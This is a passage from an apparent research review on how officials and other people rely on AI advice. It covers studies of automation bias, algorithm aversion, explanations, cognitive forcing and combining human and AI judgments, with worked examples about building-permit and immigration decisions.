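The experiment was favourable to this kind of advice. Participants got immediate feedback, so they could learn what the confidence meant, and few real systems score as high as 0.99 on how informative their confidence is. The radiologists also saw probabilities, and the middling ones misled them. An agency will seldom have to choose between accuracy and informative confidence. Li and Steyvers compared about 100 versions of language models on a reading test and found that the more accurate ones usually had more informative confidence too (a correlation of 0.84).

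### Combining judgments without showing the advice

If people misjudge how advice relates to what they already know, one remedy is to withhold the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

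The researchers tested the procedure on ten existing datasets of decisions that people had made with and without AI advice, rather than running it live. They calculated what every possible pair of unaided people would have decided with the AI. The data contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The tasks were diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, classifying reviews, detecting deepfakes and false headlines, and predicting rearrest.

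The procedure was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

If *p* is each person's accuracy, *a* is the AI's accuracy and all errors are independent, the accuracy of the procedure is:

*pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + *pa*(1 − *p*)

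The three terms cover the cases in which the first official and the AI are both right, only the official is right, and only the AI is right. If officials are right 75 percent of the time and the AI is right 80 percent of the time, about 86 percent of final decisions are right, and 35 of every 100 cases need a second official.

Most of the gain came from correct AI answers that contradicted the first person, which made up 21 percent of all cases. People who received these answers as advice adopted them only 34 percent of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI 71 percent of the time. Advice worked better in the 13 percent of cases where the first person was right and the AI was wrong. People who saw the advice kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time, while the second person sided with the first only 47 percent of the time. Compared with advice, the procedure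 gained about 8 points in the first group and lost about 4 in the second.

Keeping judgments separate prevents people from influencing one another, but their errors can still be related, as the 47 percent figure also shows. A second person who had never seen the AI's answer made the same mistake as the AI more often than not, probably because the cases were hard for both.

The comparison favours the procedure in one respect, because it could use two people per case and the advised decisions used only one. Berger and colleagues did not test whether a second person would have helped as much if both had seen the advice. The procedure is also far less accurate than the AI alone when people perform very poorly. On hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. If their errors were independent, the formula gives the procedure an accuracy of about 70 percent.

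If an immigration service adopted this procedure, a person would still approve every decision, but perhaps a fifth to a half of applications would need a second official. That official's skill matters a great deal. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, people of medium skill did 9.7 points better with a highly skilled second person than with AI advice, and 3.3 points worse with a low-skilled one.

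## Whether people can tell good advice from bad

Keeping the software's recommendation from officials makes sense only if they would use it badly. The weighting premise is that officials give the recommendation the weight it deserves. In a yes-or-no decision, that means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, call this ideal "appropriate reliance" and contrast it with stubborn rejection and complacent acceptance.

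### How experimenters measure reliance

An experimenter who records a person's answer before and after the advice can express over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice) as rates:

over-reliance rate = right answers given up for wrong advice / right first answers that wrong advice contradicted

under-reliance rate = wrong answers kept despite right advice / wrong first answers that right advice contradicted

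Suppose an official is right about 75 of 100 dormer applications, the software is right about 80, and their errors are unrelated. The table shows one way the official might respond to the advice.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Changed answers | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |

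The over-reliance rate is 3/15, or 20 percent, and the under-reliance rate is 8/20, or 40 percent. Accuracy rises from 75 to 84 percent.

The official ends up agreeing with the software in 80 cases, but had reached the same answer in 65 of them before seeing the advice, so high agreement alone is not evidence of over-reliance. Agreement with wrong advice can also overstate the harm the advice does. The official ends up agreeing with 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations, but had made the same mistake alone in 5 of those cases, so the advice caused only 3 errors. Wang and Baiocchi's models include this baseline agreement as the probability that someone who has never used the software agrees with it.

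By these measures, people in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed had an over-reliance rate of 20 percent and an under-reliance rate of 66 percent.

### Wrong advice in a hiring task

Experimenters who record only one answer per case need a control group that decides the same cases without advice. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) had such a group in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*. They also chose at random which cases came with wrong advice, so the errors did not fall mainly on difficult cases, unlike in the immigration experiment, where they probably did.

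In five online experiments, 1,403 students and human resources employees each read 16 résumés and judged whether the applicants met the criteria for a job as head of quality management at a car company. Half of the applicants did. Most participants also saw the result of a supposed prescreening, which was right about 75 percent of the time. The table shows the share of correct judgments in the first two experiments.

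| Participants | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| Human resources employees | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |

Students agreed with wrong advice 42 percent of the time. But students without advice made the same mistakes 32 percent of the time, so the advice accounts for only about 11 of the 42 percentage points.

Wrong advice lowered students' scores by 10.6 points, while right advice raised them by 4.6. Students would have answered most questions correctly without advice, so there were more chances for wrong advice to do harm than for right advice to help. Wrong advice spoiled about 16 of every 100 answers that would have been right, and right advice corrected about 14 of every 100 that would have been wrong. Students therefore seem to have followed advice that contradicted them about equally often whether it was right or wrong, as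 one would expect if they could not tell the difference.

The human resources employees did no better. Wrong advice made about 18 of their answers wrong, and right advice corrected about 10. In the other three experiments, wrong advice made 13 to 15 answers wrong and right advice corrected 16 to 26, which suggests a modest ability to tell good advice from bad. These are net figures calculated from group averages, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

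Because three-quarters of the advice was right, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Advised students averaged 69.0 percent and advised employees 67.5 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for both groups without advice. If the employees had reacted the same way to more accurate software, it would have had to be right about 79 percent of the time for them to do as well as they did without advice.

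### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

Automation bias is a form of over-reliance in which people let an automated system replace their own checking. Research on it began in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. It concluded that the students without the computer performed better. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported the result as a warning about modern cockpit design.

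Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep their aircraft on a moving target. They also watched gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. There were 100 such events. For half of the students, an automated monitor announced the events and told them what to do. It was right about 88 events, failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on 6. The students knew that the monitor could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

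A student makes an omission error by missing an event because the monitor is silent, and a commission error by obeying a wrong instruction that the gauges contradict. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figure of "about 6" follows from the total.

| Events | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor right (88) | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Monitor silent (6) | 5.8 | 3.6 |
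| Monitor wrong (6) | about 6 | 2.1 |
| All (100) | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the monitor did much worse on the 12 events where it failed, which fits the published conclusion. But they handled about 11 more events correctly when it was right and about 6 fewer when it was wrong, so they did better overall. The experiment is famous for demonstrating automation bias, but it also supports the hypothesis that advice makes decisions more correct. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are, since one ignored warning on a real flight may matter more than many late button presses.

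The students underestimated the monitor, so overestimating it cannot explain why they followed it. They thought that it announced about 81 percent of events and that about 82 percent of its instructions were right, when both figures were 94 percent. Those who felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors. Checking a gauge also meant looking away from the target, which needed constant attention, so some reliance on the monitor was sensible. But the students relied on it too much, obeying two-thirds of its wrong instructions.

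### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgment to an algorithm that performs better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on it with 2,367 participants. In the first, people and a statistical model each used the same eight facts from business students' applications to predict how well each student had done compared with their classmates.

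Before a paid round, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the true results. Others made 15 forecasts and saw how they had done, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten students. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if its forecasts had been more accurate than theirs.

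The same thing happened when people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, although human forecasts had nearly twice the error of the model's. Of all the participants who saw both kinds of forecast, 83 percent saw the model do better.

Differences in confidence may explain this. In every experiment that varied what people saw, seeing the model's mistakes reduced confidence in the model, while seeing human mistakes seldom had a measurable effect on confidence in the human. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. People's average confidence in their own ability was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own forecasts, a difference that was not statistically significant.

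It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model, which missed a student's true position by about 22 percentiles on average. If the students were evenly spread over the class, always guessing the middle would have missed by 25. The participants missed by nearly 27, so their worse mistake was judging their own estimates too leniently.

The participants had to accept or reject the model for the whole round, whereas an official can follow some recommendations and overrule others. A follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Leaving the final decision to officials may therefore make them more willing to use good software, although their changes could still make the results less accurate.

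Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference, with lay people following advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people who had not yet seen the model's forecasts had more confidence in it than in human forecasts. Their participants also seemed more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. People may welcome an algorithm in place of another adviser but resist letting it replace their own judgment.

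### Advice that fits what people already think

Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a prior view or a stereotype and rejecting it otherwise. Selten and colleagues tested it with 124 Dutch police officers, who had to help close off the area around a burglary, an ATM robbery or a stabbing. A mock AI system recommended one of two locations where the suspects might pass. Interviews with officers had established which location fitted their professional judgment. After an ATM robbery, for instance, they expected the suspects to head for the highway in a fast car.

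Across 294 decisions, officers rated their trust in a recommendation about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when it fitted this judgment. Each additional point of trust was associated with about 28 percent higher odds of following the recommendation. If trust caused this, a 0.4-point difference would raise the odds by only about 10 percent. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) reports a similar pattern among psychologists, who were more willing to accept an AI's triage recommendations when these matched expert judgment.

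Trusting advice more when it matches one's own view is not necessarily a bias, though Selten and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias. In the dormer example, the official and the software initially agree in 65 cases and are right in 60 of them, or 92 percent. When the software contradicts the official, its advice is right in 20 of 35 cases, or 57 percent. An ideal official would therefore trust matching advice much more, but would not reject all contradictory advice, since it is still right more often than not.

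The police experiment cannot show whether officers made that mistake, because neither location was objectively correct. The analysis also left out a group that had received no recommendation, so it cannot rule out that officers who went to the recommended location near the highway would have gone there anyway.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed the prediction more readily when it forecast poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm.

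The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a childcare benefits scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm, with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not apply to civil servants in more ordinary times.

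Selective adherence of this kind may not show up in overall accuracy. Suppose software wrongly predicts poor performance for five majority teachers and five minority teachers. One school board accepts two of the wrong predictions in each group, while another accepts one about majority teachers and three about minority teachers. Both boards make four errors, but the second treats minority teachers worse than majority teachers.

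Experts can also reject the advice that would correct their mistakes. González, De Martini and colleagues studied how Colombian police officers judge crime levels from reported crimes in *All Cops Are Bayesian*. If residents report 60 percent of crimes in one neighbourhood and 30 percent in another, 60 reports from the first and 30 from the second both indicate about 100 crimes. Officers tended to overestimate crime where residents reported a larger share of it. An algorithm corrected for the difference in reporting rates, but the officers who neglected this difference overrode the corrections, so their predictions did not improve.

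### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement about automation bias arises because studies make different comparisons. Skitka and colleagues compared people given automated advice with people given none. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. By their standard, people who follow every wrong recommendation show no automation bias if they would follow a human expert just as readily. The hiring experiments made both comparisons. Wrong advice lowered scores, but in the first two experiments it made no reliable difference whether participants thought the advice came from software or from a colleague. An agency worried about wrong decisions should care mainly about the comparison with no advice.

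Differences between the tasks could explain why the student pilots followed wrong instructions while the business forecasters abandoned a better model. The pilots were busy, and the monitor saved them effort. The forecasters had nothing else to do, and they saw the true result after every practice forecast, so they could easily see the model's errors. However, no experiment here varied workload and feedback together. The format of the advice may also matter. When Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers instead of one, accuracy did not fall even on questions the model got wrong.

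Stakes explain less, because none of these decisions affected a real flight, applicant or suspect. In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who earned a bonus for coming within 20 percentiles of the right answer were less likely to choose the model than those who had to come within 5. The easier target made them more confident in their own forecasts, but not in the model's. Officials may likewise be most inclined to ignore software on cases that seem easy.

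### Expertise and training

Experienced participants in the immigration experiment did better than inexperienced ones, but their lead was at least as large without any advice, so it does not show that they were better at recognising wrong advice. The human resources employees in the hiring task over-relied on advice despite their professional knowledge. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in scenarios that allowed both omission and commission errors. Some pilots later "remembered" warning signs that they would have expected to see but that had never appeared.

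The researchers also tried to make some of the pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this did not significantly improve it. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers did not create that feeling, so careful pilots may just be more likely to have it.

Expertise can also make people rely too little on algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues found that experienced forecasters relied on it less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen with the same result. Experts have more reason to trust their own judgment, but they can't necessarily tell when the software is right.

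Experts can also come to trust a system more without making better judgments. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), explaining a predictive policing system with both text and images raised retired police officers' trust in it but did not improve their decisions.

Training can directly address the software's failures. In a second flight experiment, Skitka gave 144 students, flying alone or in pairs, one of three kinds of instruction. She told one group that they could check the monitor's instructions and another group that they had to check them. The last group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

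| Training | Average commission errors out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
| Had to check | 3.31 |
| Had to check, and learned about the errors | 2.59 |

Learning about the errors reduced the share of wrong instructions that students obeyed from 64 to 43 percent. It did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because people can check a wrong instruction but get no cue when the monitor is silent. Requiring students to check had no clear effect, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. A second crew member did not help either, so having two officials look at the same recommendation may not help agencies catch errors. The students flew right after the training, so the experiment does not show whether the effect of the training would last for months in an office.

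### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the software's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021, along with two other ways of making people think: delaying the advice and showing it only on request. Taken together, the three methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing advice and an explanation straight away, but participants liked them less.

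Answering first may also make people defend their answer against good advice, so an agency has to weigh one error against the other. Suppose it lowers the official's over-reliance rate from 20 to 10 percent but raises the under-reliance rate from 40 to 50 percent. The effect on 100 dormer applications depends on how good the software is:

| Software's accuracy | Errors avoided | Errors added | Net effect |
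|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 more right |
| 80% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 fewer right |
| 90% | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 fewer right |

As software improves, officials have fewer of its mistakes to catch and more good advice that they might wrongly reject. Having officials decide before they see the advice therefore suits weak software better than strong software, unless it can reduce over-reliance without increasing under-reliance. It also gives the agency a record of unaided judgments, which the agency needs to interpret disagreements between officials and the software.

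### When reliance changes from case to case

Most of these experiments lasted a single session and reported an average over all the cases in it, which doesn't show whether the effect of the advice changed along the way. Suppose advice raised accuracy by an average of 2 percentage points over 40 cases. The gain may have been steady, may have fallen from 10 points to −6 as people stopped checking, or may have risen from −6 to 10 as people learned where the software fails. An agency that keeps the software for years would benefit if the effect rose but suffer if it fell.

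Wang and Baiocchi model three ways behaviour might change. With growing automation bias, people agree with the software more often as they use it more. With alert fatigue, each wrong recommendation makes them less likely to agree with later ones. With calibrated reliance, they gradually agree more with right advice and less with wrong advice.

All three cause problems for a common experimental design, in which chance decides for each case whether a person sees advice. If people see advice in half of their cases, they get only half the exposure they would get at work. Under growing automation bias, the long-run error in the estimated effect on accuracy is:

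−(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1)*b*

Here *p* is the share of cases with advice, *a* is the software's accuracy, and *b* is how much full exposure raises the probability that a person agrees with the software. If *p* is 0.5, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2, the experiment underestimates the gain by 6 percentage points. If advice raises agreement by another 10 percentage points from the start, the true long-run gain is 18 points, but the experiment's estimate is 12.

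In the model, growing automation bias raises accuracy because people are assumed to become equally more likely to accept right and wrong advice, and software that is right 80 percent of the time gives four right recommendations for every wrong one. If people instead mainly stop catching errors they used to catch, accuracy could fall.

Alert fatigue makes the same design overestimate the benefit, because people who see advice in only half of their cases also see fewer wrong recommendations. For software that is better than chance, the overestimate is largest at an accuracy of 75 percent. Such software is wrong often enough to discourage people from using it, but right often enough that ignoring it makes their decisions worse. In this model, people soon find out when advice was wrong, as the business forecasters did. Immigration officials may rarely find out, so for them fatigue from visible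 errors may be a smaller danger than growing automation bias.

Giving each person advice either always or never avoids this distortion, but it does not show how much of the effect comes from habit. Wang and Baiocchi therefore recommend adding people who start or stop at staggered times, which they call a stepped double wedge design. On the fourth day of a trial, for example, researchers could make these comparisons:

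- People who start today against people who have never had advice, to measure the immediate effect.
- People who have had advice since the first day against people who start today, to measure the effect of habituation.
- People who lose it today against people who have never had it, to measure whether using the software changed their own skill.

If an agency finds that advice harms decisions at first but helps later, its officials should practise on old cases before they use the advice on real ones. If an early benefit fades, the agency needs to find out whether officials have begun to accept all the advice or to ignore it all, because the remedies differ. Interviews could help, as could measuring over-reliance and under-reliance separately at each stage.

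The design needs many participants because only some of them contribute to each comparison. In the simulations of growing automation bias, it needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than the case-by-case design when *b* was 0.2, and more than about 3,700 when *b* was 0.05. The software must also stay the same throughout the trial, which rules out language models that adapt to their users. Officials in the same office may share their opinions of the software, so researchers may have to assign whole offices to a schedule instead of individual officials.

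## Whether explanations and visible rules help people catch errors

Besides training its officials, an agency can change what the software shows them. Officials who see how a system reached its recommendation might notice its errors. The immigration experiment's transparency hypothesis is based on this idea, and participants made more correct decisions with business rules than with machine learning. But "transparency" can mean several things, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

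### Rules, after-the-fact explanations and confidence

When rules are readable, such as the one about dormers in the protected centre, the official sees the system's actual reasoning. He or she can check the facts against the drawings and the rule against the building code.

Many machine learning models are too complex to read in this way, so developers add an explanation afterwards. A common method is to vary the model's inputs, record how its output changes, and report which inputs mattered most. The result only approximates the model's reasoning and can be misleading. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, distinguishes three forms:

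- Feature attribution lists the inputs that counted for or against the recommendation, such as the side of the house the window is on. For images, it is often a heatmap that colours the areas that mattered most.
- A counterfactual describes a small change that would have led to a different recommendation, such as a window half a metre narrower.
- An example-based explanation shows similar cases and their outcomes.

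A confidence level gives no reason at all. It can help the official decide which recommendations to check, but not what to look for.

### How an explanation can expose an error or hide it

Suppose the software recommends refusing a dormer because the window faces the street, when it faces the garden. To catch the error, the official has to read the reason, compare it with the drawings and notice the mismatch. The official still has to work out the right decision, because another rule might forbid the dormer anyway.

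A recommendation can also be wrong when the reason given for it is true. Suppose a system recommends refusal because a window faces the street. The window does face the street, but the building code exempts houses built after 1950, and the developers left out that exemption. An official who checks the stated reason will find it correct and may become more confident in an unlawful refusal. Reading the system's rules would reveal the omission only if the official remembered the exemption.

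Explanations can also make people accept advice without checking it. An official may assume a system is competent just because it gives reasons. An explanation draws attention to the evidence for the recommendation. For example, if software highlights the positive opening of a product review, a reader may not read as far as the complaint at the end.

Explanations that persuade people to follow the software can raise overall accuracy if the software is usually right, as growing automation bias does in Wang and Baiocchi's model. Higher overall accuracy is therefore not evidence that explanations help people catch errors.

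### The average effect

Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles in which people classified cases, with separate groups for each kind of support. People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no support (*g* = 0.52, 95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76, 4,589 participants), but that gain includes the benefit of the advice itself. People who received an explanation did only slightly better than people who received advice without one (*g* = 0.09, 95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants).

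The average effect of an explanation, a *g* of 0.09, would be roughly a quarter of a case out of 30 in the immigration experiment, where the standard deviation in the machine learning condition was about 3 cases. The difference between rules and machine learning in that experiment was about 0.39 on the same scale. It is more than four times as large, which is a reason to suspect that something besides visible reasoning contributed to it.

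Haag also rated each study's risk of bias from flaws such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of participants after the experiment had begun. The added benefit of explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The gain over no support did not follow this pattern. It was 0.62 in low-risk studies and 0.37 in those with some concerns, a difference that could be due to chance.

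The type of explanation made no clear difference. The added benefit was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these figures did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.49). The estimate for counterfactuals is imprecise, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.21. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains with explanations, but it compared results across different experiments, while Haag compared groups within the same experiments.

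Most of the studies that Haag pooled used after-the-fact explanations, so they provide little evidence about readable rules. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) cites two studies that found no significant difference in decision performance between readable models and after-the-fact explanations. Business rules may still be a special case, because an official who knows the law can check the rules against it.

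### When people accept more advice, right or wrong

Some of the early enthusiasm about explanations may have arisen because they persuaded people to agree with the AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies in which explanations had improved people's accuracy, and found that in almost every case the AI alone would have been more accurate still. People in those studies could improve just by agreeing with the AI more often.

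Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. All participants who received advice saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

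On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw the words the AI based its answer on reached 88 percent. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. With only about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as Haag's average. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 1,900 people per group.

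Accuracy measured separately for right and wrong advice is more informative than overall accuracy. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 84 percent of the beer reviews, so a one-point gain in accuracy on those reviews would offset a loss of about five points on the rest.

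For the logic questions, the researchers wrote arguments for right and wrong answers in the same tone, so participants could not spot a wrong answer by how clumsily it was argued. When the AI was unsure, some participants saw arguments for its top two answers. These participants agreed with its first choice less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. People working alone found most of those reviews easy. Participants learned after each answer whether it was correct, so they may have seen the AI make obvious mistakes and become more careful.

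In 2026, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, examined the attitudes that might lead people to accept wrong advice. They asked 200 online participants whether each of 12 cars was priced above or below $15,000. About half the participants saw which features of the car had most influenced the AI's answer. The AI was originally 98 percent accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right only half the time.

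Participants switched an average of 1.0 right answers to wrong ones after wrong advice and corrected 0.6 wrong answers, so the advice lowered their scores by about 0.4 correct answers out of 12. The published correlations imply that people with explanations made about 0.3 more harmful changes than people without them, and less than 0.1 more helpful ones. Both differences could be due to chance.

A questionnaire gave clearer results. Participants who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful changes. Among people with similar attitudes, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful changes. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency can help people resist wrong advice but also raises their trust in it. However, they randomly assigned the explanations but not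 the attitudes, so participants who had followed the AI may have described it as competent afterwards to justify their choices.

### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

Explanations helped much more in two experiments reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory had about ten seconds per board to inspect images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In the other, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100 and knew that a score below 90 suggested a problem. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas.

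The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of problem images that people identified and the share of normal images they passed.

| Task and measure | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Circuit boards: right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Circuit boards: wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
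| X-rays: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| X-rays: right predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| X-rays: wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Factory workers who saw heatmaps accepted more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones, so the heatmaps did more than persuade them to agree with the AI. But the AI's own scores imply that it was wrong on only 5 of the 200 boards, so nearly all of the gain came from accepting correct predictions. On average, workers with heatmaps caught about half an error more than the others and overruled about ten fewer correct predictions.

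Radiologists with heatmaps also followed more of the AI's correct predictions, but they overruled slightly fewer of its wrong ones. The AI was wrong on only 5 of the X-rays, so this difference may be due to chance. Either way, the X-ray experiment provides no evidence that heatmaps help people catch errors.

Whether the radiologists achieved synergy depends on the measure. With heatmaps, their balanced accuracy was slightly higher than the AI's 82.2 percent. By ordinary accuracy, they got about 79 percent of the X-rays right, compared with 71 percent without heatmaps and 90 percent for the AI alone. They found 90 percent of the X-rays with lesions, while the AI found 71 percent, but they raised many more false alarms. A hospital might accept that tradeoff because missing a lesion is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

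### When checking is cheaper than deciding afresh

Heatmaps may have worked so well on circuit boards because they saved so much work for people who wanted to check the advice. The participants' expertise probably does not explain the result, because when Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with online workers, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers.

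In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors, in five studies with 731 participants. People had to decide which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

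In the first study, with 340 participants, highlighted paths reduced over-reliance on large mazes, where following a path is much easier than searching for one, but not on small or medium mazes. Accuracy on large mazes also improved. In later studies, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. Written directions such as "left, up, right" took more work to check than a highlighted path, because people had to trace them through the maze. A larger payment for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

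Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Suppose an official would spend up to five minutes to avoid a wrong decision, and that checking a recommendation reveals any error. A check is then worth at most one minute if the software is wrong one time in five, and at most 15 seconds if it is wrong one time in twenty. As software improves, explanations must become quicker to check, or officials will have good reason to ignore them.

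The experiments may disagree largely because some explanations make the AI's answer easier to check than others. A heatmap shows a factory worker where to look on a crowded circuit board, and a missing component is easy to see once the worker looks there. A heatmap also shows a radiologist where to look, but the radiologist still has to judge whether a faint shadow is a lesion. Highlighted words don't show whether a review is positive overall, so people have to read the review to check the AI's answer. Someone who learns that mileage most influenced a car's estimated price still has to work out what the car is worth.

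Fok similarly argues that explanations produce synergy, where a person and an algorithm together do better than either alone, only if they let people verify the answer. A table of 29 earlier results supports this. All 5 results for explanations that allowed verification showed synergy. Of the 24 for explanations that did not, 21 showed no synergy, and the other 3 showed synergy even without the explanation. But Fok classified the explanations after the results were known, which may have made the pattern look neater than it is.

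The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong suggestion came with a visibly impossible path. In an asylum case, an official can quickly check a claim that two dates in the file conflict, but no explanation lets the official check as quickly whether an applicant's fear of persecution is well founded. An agency can therefore expect explanations to expose factual errors more often than errors of judgment.

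### Making people think before they accept advice

Even an easily checked explanation is useless if nobody checks it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think, which they called cognitive forcing functions: having them decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

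The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient.

| Cases | No AI | Explained advice at once | Explained advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the advice was wrong, but people still did much worse on those cases than people without AI. Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy across all cases. Based on the averages, it appears to have lowered accuracy when the advice was right from roughly 72 to 67 percent, which cancelled most of the gain.

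Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, but not more mentally demanding. They also liked and trusted these designs slightly less on average, though the differences were not statistically significant. Across the whole experiment, people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when its advice was wrong. An agency that chose the design its officials preferred might therefore get the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

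A 30-second delay before each recommendation would also keep an official who handles 400 a day waiting for a total of three hours and twenty minutes. The agency could limit delays to the cases where a mistake would be most serious.

Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the advice was wrong, participants who enjoy demanding mental work completed the whole task correctly in 11 percent of cases with forcing and 2 percent without it. Among the other participants, the rate rose from 3 to 6 percent with forcing, which could be due to chance. Both groups became better at the easier step of identifying the right ingredient.

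### A fair test of rules against machine learning

The immigration experiment cannot show whether visible rules helped people catch errors, because its two systems made different mistakes and its screens differed in several ways. A fair test would give every group the same recommendations on the same cases and vary only the explanation.

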